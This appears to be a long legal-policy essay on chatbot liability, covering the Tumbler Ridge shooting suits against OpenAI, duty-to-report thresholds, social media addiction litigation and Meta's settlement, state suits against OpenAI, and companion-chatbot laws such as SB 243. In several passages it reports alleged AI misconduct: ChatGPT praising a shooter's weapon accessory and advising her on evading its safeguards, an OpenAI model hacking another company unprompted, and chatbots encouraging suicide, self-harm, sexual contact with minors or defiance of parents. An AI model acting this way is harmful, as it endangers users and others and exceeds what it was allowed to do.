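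The company had banned her account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required before referring a case to the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

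Some employees apparently disagreed with that decision. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that staff had urged the company's leaders to contact the police. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province, which is also suing OpenAI, alleges that those leaders rejected an internal recommendation to do so. This doesn't necessarily contradict O'Leary's letter, since people can read the same messages and disagree about whether they are serious enough to report. But OpenAI can't easily claim that it had no way of knowing about Van Rootselaar, so it has to argue that what it knew was not enough to require a report.

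O'Leary also wrote that under OpenAI's current criteria, the company "would refer" the June 2025 account to the police. The families will want a jury to see that sentence. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. But O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". If OpenAI adopted them before February 10, that rule would not keep them out of evidence, and the families could ask why nobody rechecked the accounts OpenAI had banned under the old criteria.

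Causation is harder for the families to prove. They must show that a call to the police in the summer of 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting the following February. A warning may not be enough, since the campus police in *Tarasoff* received one and still let Poddar go.

The Tumbler Ridge suits also concern what ChatGPT said. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes reports in the magazine Mother Jones that the chatbot praised a weapon accessory Van Rootselaar had made and advised her on getting around its safeguards. If the logs support those reports, the families may not need to rely on *Tarasoff*.

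The first families sued in California in April 2026. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that thirty more people who had been present at the shooting filed complaints in federal court in San Francisco on September 2. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims. British Columbia filed its suit later that month.

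OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the survivors' and families' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting involves local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. The witnesses and records are also in British Columbia. The plaintiffs can answer that the people who decided not to call the police worked for a San Francisco company. If OpenAI wins this motion, the cases may produce no American ruling on duty.

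On December 3, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs, with exceptions such as tactical advice about weapons. Her order concerned secrecy and did not settle whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

### What a duty to report would require

Mistakes do less harm under a duty not to help a would-be killer than under a duty to report one. A chatbot that wrongly refuses a novelist's question about guns annoys the novelist, who then looks elsewhere, whereas a mistaken report by the company may bring armed police to the novelist's door.

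OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a policy published the day before the first Tumbler Ridge suits were filed, describes how the company tries to find and report dangerous users. Software scans conversations for signs of danger, and trained reviewers read the flagged conversations in context. They escalate the most serious cases for a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

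Very few users are planning an attack, so even accurate detection software will mostly flag people who aren't. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning a serious attack. The software catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, or about 100,000 people. It therefore flags more than 1,100 innocent users for every attacker it catches.

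Human reviewers can remove most of these, but how many depends on their threshold. They might require the user to have mentioned a target, a weapon and a date, or only to have shown a worrying interest in violence.

| Threshold for telling the police (invented numbers) | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Innocent users reported | Innocent users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 70 | 60 | 2 |
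| Middle | 72 | 28 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Loose | 81 | 19 | 5,000 | 62 |

The middle threshold looks quite good. One report in fifteen would concern a real attacker, and if the police spent 20 hours on each report, about a dozen officers could handle a year's worth. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one means reporting about 22 more innocent people for each extra attacker. Moving from the middle to the loose one means reporting about 444 more for each extra attacker, which is much harder to defend.

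These results depend heavily on how rare attackers are. If 10 of the 100 million users were attackers, rather than 100, the middle threshold would produce about 139 reports of innocent people for each report of an attacker. Police also can't stop everyone they hear about. Under every threshold, reviewers would read the private conversations of about 100,000 innocent people.

The law professor Emily Laidlaw made a similar point about Canada after the shooting. She said in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", but she thought Canada could pass some kind of reporting law.

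People may also stop confiding in anyone who might report them. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* predicted that patients would avoid treatment and that violence would increase as a result. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared states that adopted mandatory duties to warn at different times and estimated that such laws raised homicides by about 5 percent. This is weak evidence about OpenAI, because it is one study of a rare crime and a chatbot isn't treatment. But people were angry when they learned in August 2025 that OpenAI scanned conversations and might report some to the police, as Al-Sibai described in Futurism. Privacy advocates told Osman (2026) that efforts to prevent another tragedy could expose Canadians' intimate conversations with chatbots.

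A narrower duty would apply only after employees had read the messages and recognized a threat. It would avoid most of the problems in the table, because the company would already have found the messages. It would also cover Tumbler Ridge better than Florida State. But a company could escape the duty by not looking. Under *Tarasoff*, therapists can't escape their duty this way, because it also covers threats they should have recognized. A court that applied the same rule to chatbots would in effect require companies to monitor everyone.

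American law on child sexual abuse material accepts this drawback. Online services must report the material when they know about it, but they don't have to search for it. Many search anyway. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. So a duty based on knowledge doesn't always keep companies from searching. Threats are harder to identify, though, because software can match a known illegal image almost exactly, while a sentence about killing someone may be a plan, a joke or part of a screenplay.

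### What OpenAI and Canada have changed

OpenAI's published policy has become firmer. In August 2025 the company wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats to the police. In its April 2026 policy, it says that it does notify them, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Measured against the invented thresholds, OpenAI has moved from somewhere near the strict one toward the middle one. It has also promised Canada a direct contact for the police and better detection of banned users who come back. Banning is a milder step than calling the police, and a court has already ordered OpenAI to block the account of one alleged stalker.

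OpenAI sets these rules itself and can change them. Laidlaw noted that each AI company decides for itself when to inform the police. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the national police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Such a review might have caught Van Rootselaar's first account after the criteria changed.

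The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026, four months after the shooting. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that the bill would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission to enforce it. Chatbot companies would have to act responsibly and have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). They would also have to report their criteria for notifying the police about dangerous users, a requirement that JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

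Reporting the criteria is a much lighter obligation than reporting the users. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Geist (2026), a critic of Canada's earlier online harms bill, had argued in March for starting with full disclosure of companies' safety policies and how they enforce them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warned that making companies monitor and report private conversations would raise serious privacy and constitutional concerns, and wanted rules on chatbot design.

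Disclosure is a sensible place to start, because outsiders cannot judge a company's threshold without knowing what it is and how often it fails. Companies would still choose their own thresholds, but a company that had published its criteria would find it harder to explain to a court why it had ignored them.

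## How verdicts and settlements become design rules

Canada's bill would let each chatbot company choose its own threshold for calling the police. In the United States, lawsuits over social media have already led to stricter rules, without a vote by any legislature. Under a court order from August 2026, Meta must cut teenagers off from Instagram and Facebook after two hours a day, and block them after midnight, unless a parent lifts the limits. The social media lawsuits are several years ahead of the ones over chatbots and rest on many of the same claims.

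### The ruling that let the negligence claims proceed

In a large group of California cases, children and parents alleged that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted young users, causing depression, eating disorders and self-harm. The companies filed a demurrer, asking the court to dismiss the claims. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court dismissed most of the thirteen claims but let the families sue all the companies for negligence and Meta for fraudulent concealment (*Defendants' Demurrer to Master Complaint and Three Short Form Complaints*, 2023).

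Kuhl rejected the product liability claims because she did not think the platforms were products. Everyone expects a lawn mower to cut grass, so a jury can start from that when deciding whether one is defective. But a grandmother may use Facebook only to see pictures of her grandchildren, while a business uses it to find customers, and the software adapts to both. Kuhl thought it made more sense to ask whether the companies had been careless.

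In *Garcia*, by contrast, Judge Conway treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. Kuhl's reasoning would apply at least as well to chatbots, since a chatbot writes a new reply for each user. OpenAI could cite it in the San Francisco cases, although it would not be binding there.

Kuhl weighed the *Rowland* factors for the negligence claims and found no good reason to exempt the companies from the general duty of reasonable care. The families alleged that the companies wanted children to use the apps compulsively and knew from their own research that this could hurt them. Snap, for example, had allegedly studied "streaks", which count the days in a row that two friends have exchanged messages. In its 2018 research, over a third of users said it was extremely or very important to keep a streak going.

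Neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment blocked the negligence claim, because the families blamed features such as endless scrolling and late-night notifications rather than other users' posts. Still assuming that the allegations were true, Kuhl also considered whether liability would prevent future harm. She wrote that, with so many plaintiffs, it was "likely to induce a change of conduct" by the companies.

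The cases then took two more years to approach a jury trial. Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, reported that Kuhl denied the companies summary judgment that November and sent three cases to bellwether trials. A bellwether trial tests one of many similar cases, and both sides use the result to estimate what the rest are worth.

### How a $6 million verdict can cost billions

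The first jury heard the case of K.G.M., a young woman who said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The votes were 10 to 2, and a civil verdict in California needs only nine of twelve jurors. A Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, but an appeals court still could.

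Six million dollars is a trivial sum for Meta and Google. But thousands of other people and institutions were suing over similar harms, and the verdict helped everyone estimate what those claims might be worth.

Suppose a company faces 3,000 similar suits, and each plaintiff who wins will get $2 million. Its lawyers think there is a 20 percent chance that juries will be sympathetic to this kind of claim, in which case plaintiffs will win 60 percent of trials. Otherwise juries will be skeptical, and plaintiffs will win only 10 percent. Overall, a plaintiff has a 20 percent chance of winning, so the company's expected payout is $400,000 per case, or $1.2 billion for all 3,000.

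Now suppose a plaintiff wins the first trial and is awarded $2 million. A win is much more likely if juries are sympathetic, so the lawyers should raise their estimate of the chance that they are from 20 percent to 60 percent. The next plaintiff's chance of winning rises to 40 percent, and the company's expected bill for the 3,000 cases rises by $1.2 billion, to $2.4 billion.

If the company had won the first trial, the next plaintiff's chance of winning would have fallen to 15 percent and the total to $900 million. The loss changes the total more than a win would have because the lawyers had expected to win.

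Real cases vary more than this. Some plaintiffs used the apps for years, and others already had serious troubles. The lawyers who help choose the test cases may not choose typical ones. The total also includes claims by school districts and states, whose losses differ in kind. One verdict is therefore a rough guide to the remaining cases, though far better than none.

The example also helps explain why so few of these cases reach a verdict. A company that settles a test case gives up the chance of a cheap win, but it avoids the risk of a very expensive loss and keeps its executives off the witness stand. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with two plaintiffs in November 2026, during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial.

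### From damages to orders

The K.G.M. verdict did not require Meta or YouTube to change anything. Juries in injury cases award money, and a company may decide that paying is cheaper than redesigning its product. A state can also ask a judge for an injunction.

On August 6, 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to change its platforms and pay $567 million. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026) links to a report describing the money as a fund for teenagers' mental health. Lawyers call this abatement, which means paying to reduce an ongoing harm. Meta did not agree to these terms, and the order covers only New Mexico, a fairly small state.

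Four days later, the companies lost again when the Ninth Circuit rejected Meta and TikTok's appeal of a ruling that required social media companies to face more than 3,000 suits in federal court, according to The Straits Times' *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026). The judges said the appeal had come too early and did not decide whether the claims were sound. Meta still faced a trial the following week.

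### What Meta agreed to

That trial began in Oakland on August 18. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks to young users and of designing features that made them use its apps compulsively. They and other states also accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent. The four were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties, as well as changes to the apps, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026).

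On August 25 the states' lawyers showed an Instagram design director a slide from a 2023 presentation on how Meta dealt with government regulation. It read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had a settlement by six the next morning. She entered it that day as a consent judgment, a settlement that becomes a court order, so the court can punish a company for breaking it. Meta denied liability.

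The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the list in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not on the list. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*.

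Some of the terms become stricter, and more expensive for Meta, if its main rivals accept comparable ones.

| Term | Meta alone | If rivals accept comparable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for users under 18 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Default night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payments to the states over ten years | About $12.1 billion | About $17.1 billion |

The Daily Journal reported that the tighter limits would start automatically after five years. The California Attorney General's Office and *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) say that the limits depend on the rivals.

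Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block. Meta must also silence notifications to teenagers during school hours, hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer a feed without algorithmic personalization. It must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Meta has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so the deadline is around the end of February 2027.

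These limits will do little if a 14-year-old can claim to be 30, so within a year Meta must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a specified accuracy. Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways around the parental controls, and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them. But she said she would not prolong such a complicated case "for a tweak".

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff, and will report to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. But the public will get summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social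 media use* (2026).

Most of the obligations last ten years. Only the governments that signed can enforce them, so a parent whose daughter gets past the night block can't sue Meta for breaking the agreement. Individuals and school districts keep their existing claims. The agreement states that it does not set a legal standard of care outside the jurisdictions that signed it.

The settlement may still influence other cases. Experts told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement makes it harder for other platforms to argue that stricter safety measures are impractical. If Larkspur told Ben's parents that nobody can reliably identify a fifteen-year-old online, the parents would point to Meta, which will have to do it for millions of users.

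It is unclear how much K.G.M.'s verdict contributed to the settlement. It showed that a jury could blame Meta for the design of its apps. But the states were relying mainly on consumer protection and privacy law, and they were demanding more than 30,000 times what K.G.M. won. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the settlement to the evidence emerging at the states' trial and a bill pending in California. The verdict probably made the states' threat more believable, but their trial looks like the more immediate reason for the settlement.

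### Should lawyers be writing these rules?

Critics call the Meta agreement "regulation by settlement". It reads much like a statute, specifying that the school-day block on notifications runs from August 15 to June 15. But no legislature debated it, and the teenagers it affects had no vote on it and no lawyer in the negotiations.

One of their complaints is about free speech. Calvert reports an argument that the states used a settlement to get some changes that would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, saying that a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

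The states can answer that Meta agreed to the terms, and that a company is free to close its own app to teenagers at midnight. A time limit that a parent can lift also doesn't restrict any particular idea. Meta had some of the best lawyers in the country and could have waited for the verdict and appealed, though critics can fairly ask how free its choice was with $200 billion at stake.

Calvert also mentions the accusation of "regulatory capture via litigation". Meta wants its competitors to face the same limits, since teenagers who run out of time on Instagram may open TikTok instead. Meta (2026) said that its new protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. The agreement gives the states a reason to help. According to Bansal and Hendrix, the condition about rivals can be met through a settlement, a law with equivalent requirements or verified voluntary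 compliance. Calvert estimates that Google and TikTok would each pay about $5.3 billion, which would trigger a similar payment from Meta.

The more serious objection is that the settlement gives both Meta and the state a reason to want the same rules for other companies, including TikTok and YouTube, which were not parties to the case. A legislator considering a time limit for TikTok may know that passing it could bring the state more money from Meta, which is a poor reason to vote for the rule even if it might be a good one.

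The general reply to the critics is that legislatures did have a say, because they wrote the consumer protection statutes and gave attorneys general the power to sue under them. Voters in most states elect the attorney general, and the attorneys general who signed came from both parties. The parties argued in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) that the deal was fair and reasonable, and Gonzalez Rogers agreed. In California, the legislature and governor will also decide how to spend much of the money.

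These points justify the limits on Meta fairly well. They are weaker evidence that the limits are good policy, because a judge reviewing a settlement asks whether it is fair and lawful, and Gonzalez Rogers had less than a day for that review. A legislature could have held hearings on whether two hours was the right limit. But Congress and most state legislatures had years to hold such hearings, and the lawsuit forced Meta to hand over internal documents that legislators might never have obtained.

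Other critics think the agreement regulates too little. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix that it doesn't restrict infinite scroll. Katharina Kopp argued in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that Meta earns nearly all its money by selling users' attention, including young people's, to advertisers, so removing a few features doesn't change the company's aim. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified for the states, wanted Meta to be required to show through independent measurements that harm had fallen.

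Béjar's proposal would probably be the most useful addition, because Meta could obey every term about likes and notifications while teenagers remained just as unhappy. Even so, the agreement regulates the product more directly than the 1998 tobacco settlement, to which people often compare it. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) notes that the tobacco companies covered their payments by raising prices, and that a cigarette today is nearly identical to one from 1995. Most social media platforms are free, so they can't pass on the cost this way.

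### The limit on who can sue

School districts have brought some of the claims that could be most expensive. They say social media addiction forced them to spend money on counselors and on dealing with disrupted classes. A single district may be seeking costs for hundreds of students (Claims Journal, 2024).

The districts have lost in California's state courts. Kuhl dismissed the claims of four test districts in June 2024. She reasoned that a district does not itself experience addiction, and that its students' addiction does not physically injure it (Insurance Journal, 2024). At an appeal hearing in August 2026, the judges questioned whether companies could have to pay the districts' costs (Dinzeo, 2026, *California court questions schools districts' bid to recover social media costs*). Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that the judges refused to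 revive the suits in November. They rejected both the negligence claims and the public nuisance claims, which allege an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as its health or safety.

Courts that rule this way worry that the claims would have no obvious end. If Ben's school could sue Larkspur for the cost of a counselor, his father's employer might sue over the workdays his father spent at the hospital, and the family's health insurer might sue too. But a school district's lawsuit can combine harms too small for any one family to sue over. A student who loses an hour of sleep every night is unlikely to hire a lawyer, but a thousand such students can noticeably change a school.

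Gonzalez Rogers has been more receptive in federal court. In 2024 she accepted the districts' theory that the companies had deliberately encouraged compulsive use and that the schools' costs were a foreseeable result. In February 2026 she refused to dismiss the claims of Breathitt County, a rural Kentucky district, as Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026) reported. All four companies settled with the district before trial. Its lawyers said in May that about 1,200 districts were still suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). The next federal test trial is due in February 2027. For now, whether a school can recover these costs may depend on which court hears its case and which state's law applies.

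### The states turn to OpenAI

State attorneys general have begun to use the same approach against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI for deception in June 2026. In the week of the Meta settlement, Alabama opened an investigation into how an OpenAI model had hacked another American AI company without anyone asking it to, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The eight states share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints.

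The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. They say that ChatGPT has encouraged or helped with suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and fed users' delusions. They argue that the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research contributed to a false impression. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

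Some of these accusations look easier to prove than others. Courts usually treat vague praise, such as calling a product "trustworthy", as ordinary salesmanship that no sensible customer relies on. An age rating is more specific, and a parent might well rely on it. The broken pledge falls in between, because a company that meant to keep a promise and later changed its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone.

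Each state's general consumer protection statute covers deception. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act is a statute of this kind. Montana has added a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

Besides an injunction, a state can seek a penalty for each violation, up to $5,000 in Idaho and $40,000 in Iowa for ordinary consumer fraud. If a court counted each teenage user as a separate violation, a company with 50,000 teenage users in the state could face up to $250 million in Idaho or $2 billion in Iowa. Judges rarely award the maximum and may count violations differently, but the potential penalties are large enough that a state with few residents can worry a very large company.

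A deception claim won't necessarily lead to a safer product, because a company can stop deceiving people without changing what it sells. If Larkspur had advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers, it could delete the advertisement and keep offering the same chatbot Ben used. The states suing Meta also claimed that its features were unfair, which gave them a better basis for demanding a redesign. In the eight suits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs similarly argue that the flattery and imitated emotion of some models manipulate users and make them dependent. If the states want an agreement on design, this is probably the argument to press.

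OpenAI also faces less pressure from private plaintiffs than Meta did, because the 33 cases in San Francisco are few compared with the thousands over social media. In the invented example, losing the first case would add only about $13 million to the expected cost of all 33. But many of the OpenAI cases involve deaths, so the awards could be much larger than $2 million, and a loss would probably encourage more people to sue. Until that happens, the states may be the greater financial threat.

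All nine state cases are at an early stage, and no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone. The states that took Meta to trial sued it in 2023 and settled almost three years later. At that pace the October suits would end in the second half of 2029. King told Bansal and Hendrix that she thinks social media companies had five to seven years to work out how to treat children. She said AI developers should not expect even that long and that "they have to be ready now."

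## How lawsuits over chatbots turned into statutes

State legislatures took much less time to regulate companion chatbots than social media. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, less than a year after Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, and before any jury had heard her case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies |
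| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues |
| January 30, 2025 | Two California senators introduce SB 243 |
| May 9, 2025 | New York enacts a companion chatbot law |
| May 21, 2025 | Judge Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed |
| August 26, 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 10 and 11, 2025 | The California Legislature passes SB 243 |
| September 16, 2025 | Garcia and Adam's father testify in the US Senate |
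| October 13, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243 |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 243 takes effect |

Sewell's mother sued eight months after his death, and the national press appears to have covered his death only then. The bill followed about three months after the lawsuit.

### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it probably covers ChatGPT, even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a friend.

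Most of the duties correspond to something in Garcia's complaint.

| What the company must do | What Garcia alleged |
|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot isn't human, if a reasonable person could be misled | Characters insisted that they were real people |
| Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users in crisis to a hotline or similar service | Sewell told a character about his suicidal thoughts, and it answered in its role |
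| Remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Sewell spent more and more time alone with the app |
| Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexual images or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct | Characters sent Sewell sexual messages |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | The app had a rating for ages twelve and over |

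Some of these duties cover only part of what was alleged. Sewell's conversations were in text, and a character can engage in sexual role-play without showing an image or directly telling a child to do anything. The crisis protocol might not have changed much for Adam Raine either. OpenAI says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help, and a referral is the only specific step SB 243 requires in a protocol. His parents could reply that referrals alone are not enough, because the protocol must also be designed to prevent the harmful content itself.

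From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of times they referred users to crisis services.

Anyone who suffers an injury because a company broke the law can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. According to the National Law Review, California was the first state to combine specific safety rules for companion chatbots with a private right of action. The $1,000 would hardly matter to a family like Ben's, with two weeks of hospital bills, but the lawyers' fees might, because American plaintiffs usually pay their own lawyers even when they win.

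The fixed sum matters more when many people suffer small harms. Suppose a software fault stops Larkspur's reminders for a week, and 20,000 Californian teenagers each miss two of them. At $1,000 per violation, Larkspur could owe $40 million. But each teenager would have to show that the missing reminders injured them, and most would struggle to prove it.

### What the lawsuits gave the legislature

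A lawsuit can help a bill by making facts public or producing witnesses. Legislators can also copy the suit's legal theories, and companies may accept a mild statute because they fear something worse from the courts.

The public facts seem to have mattered most for SB 243. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for an April 8 hearing, reprinted some of Sewell's messages from a news report on the lawsuit. It also described a second suit, in which a Texas family alleged that chatbots had suggested self-harm to their autistic 17-year-old son and encouraged him to fight his parents' rules. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's main author, told the committee that Sewell's death had made it "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children."

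An earlier death had much less effect. In March 2023 the Brussels Times reported that a Belgian father of two had killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. His widow described his conversations with it in detail, but no American state had a companion chatbot law until 2025. The comparison is rough, because he was an adult in another country and fewer people used such chatbots then, but it suggests that a shocking transcript is not enough to bring about a law unless someone nearby keeps pressing the case. Garcia had lawyers, a named defendant and a reason to keep talking to reporters.

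Witnesses mattered more in Washington. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified on September 16, 2025, before a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who had introduced two chatbot bills by the end of October. The California Legislature had passed SB 243 five days before the hearing, so in California their testimony could have influenced only Newsom's decision to sign it. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reports that OpenAI announced new safety features for teenagers the week of the hearing, and suggests that companies taking such steps may have hoped to avoid federal regulation. Parents had also testified before state legislatures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

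SB 243 gives companies a list of tasks, most of which a programmer could complete without changing how the chatbot talks. The legal theories in the suits had little influence on the statute, which does not settle whether a chatbot is a product or describe what would make its design defective.

### Did the court ruling matter?

New York's law is the best evidence that legislators did not need a favorable ruling to act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it as part of the state budget on May 9, 2025, twelve days before Judge Conway ruled in *Garcia*. It requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts, and to remind all users every three hours that they are talking to AI. Garcia had already filed her suit, so legislators could have known about her allegations, but no judge had ruled on whether they supported a legal claim.

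The history of SB 243 also supports this. By April, before Conway's ruling, the bill already included the crisis protocol and the right to sue. Seven weeks after the ruling, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) discussed Sewell's death, the Texas suit and the Belgian case, but not the ruling.

The bill also became weaker after the ruling. The April version required regular outside audits and reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can make an app hard to put down. Legislators removed both requirements. They also narrowed the yearly reports, which would originally have included how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up suicide first. The final law requires neither count, though the second would have been very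 useful to regulators and injured families.

A ruling for the company might have mattered more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had told the Senate committee that much of the bill, including the crisis protocol, violated the First Amendment. If Conway had held in May that chatbot output was protected speech, opponents could have cited her order against the bill all summer. Instead, supporters could cite the order she did issue. Tech Oversight Project's campaign newsletter *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire* said a judge had rejected the free speech defense, which overstated Conway's provisional ruling.

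So the lawsuit probably did much to bring about SB 243, and the ruling did little. The Raine suit came too late to explain the bill's scope. Trade groups had already complained that the definition was broad enough to include general-purpose chatbots, and in July the Assembly committee defended including them because people also formed intense attachments to ChatGPT. Adam's parents sued seven weeks later, which may have made it harder for legislators to vote against the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate, which had passed an earlier version by 28 to 5.

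### How the laws spread in 2026

Five states enacted laws specifically about chatbots in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, a total that appears to include California and New York. A broader list in Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) covered fifteen states by late August. These laws share a basic design, with reminders that the chatbot isn't human and a protocol for users who mention suicide.

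State chatbot laws differ in who can enforce them. Oregon's SB 1546, signed in March 2026, lets an injured person sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Nebraska and Idaho passed similar laws in April but seem to leave enforcement mainly to the state. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in those two states and four others with Oregon's and found that they restricted private suits. The most restrictive of these bills let only the attorney general enforce them. Most also exempted chatbots built into another service, which could help Meta and Google, and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child.

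The care these laws require also varies. Oregon, Nebraska and Idaho require reminders every three hours only for minors. Connecticut requires them for adults too, and requires hourly reminders for minors. It also requires a company's crisis protocol to cover users who talk about harming someone else, which the other three states do not. If Carl had told a chatbot in Connecticut that he was going to attack his neighbor, the company would have needed a plan for responding. That plan would mainly involve referring Carl to a crisis service, so his neighbor might still get no warning.

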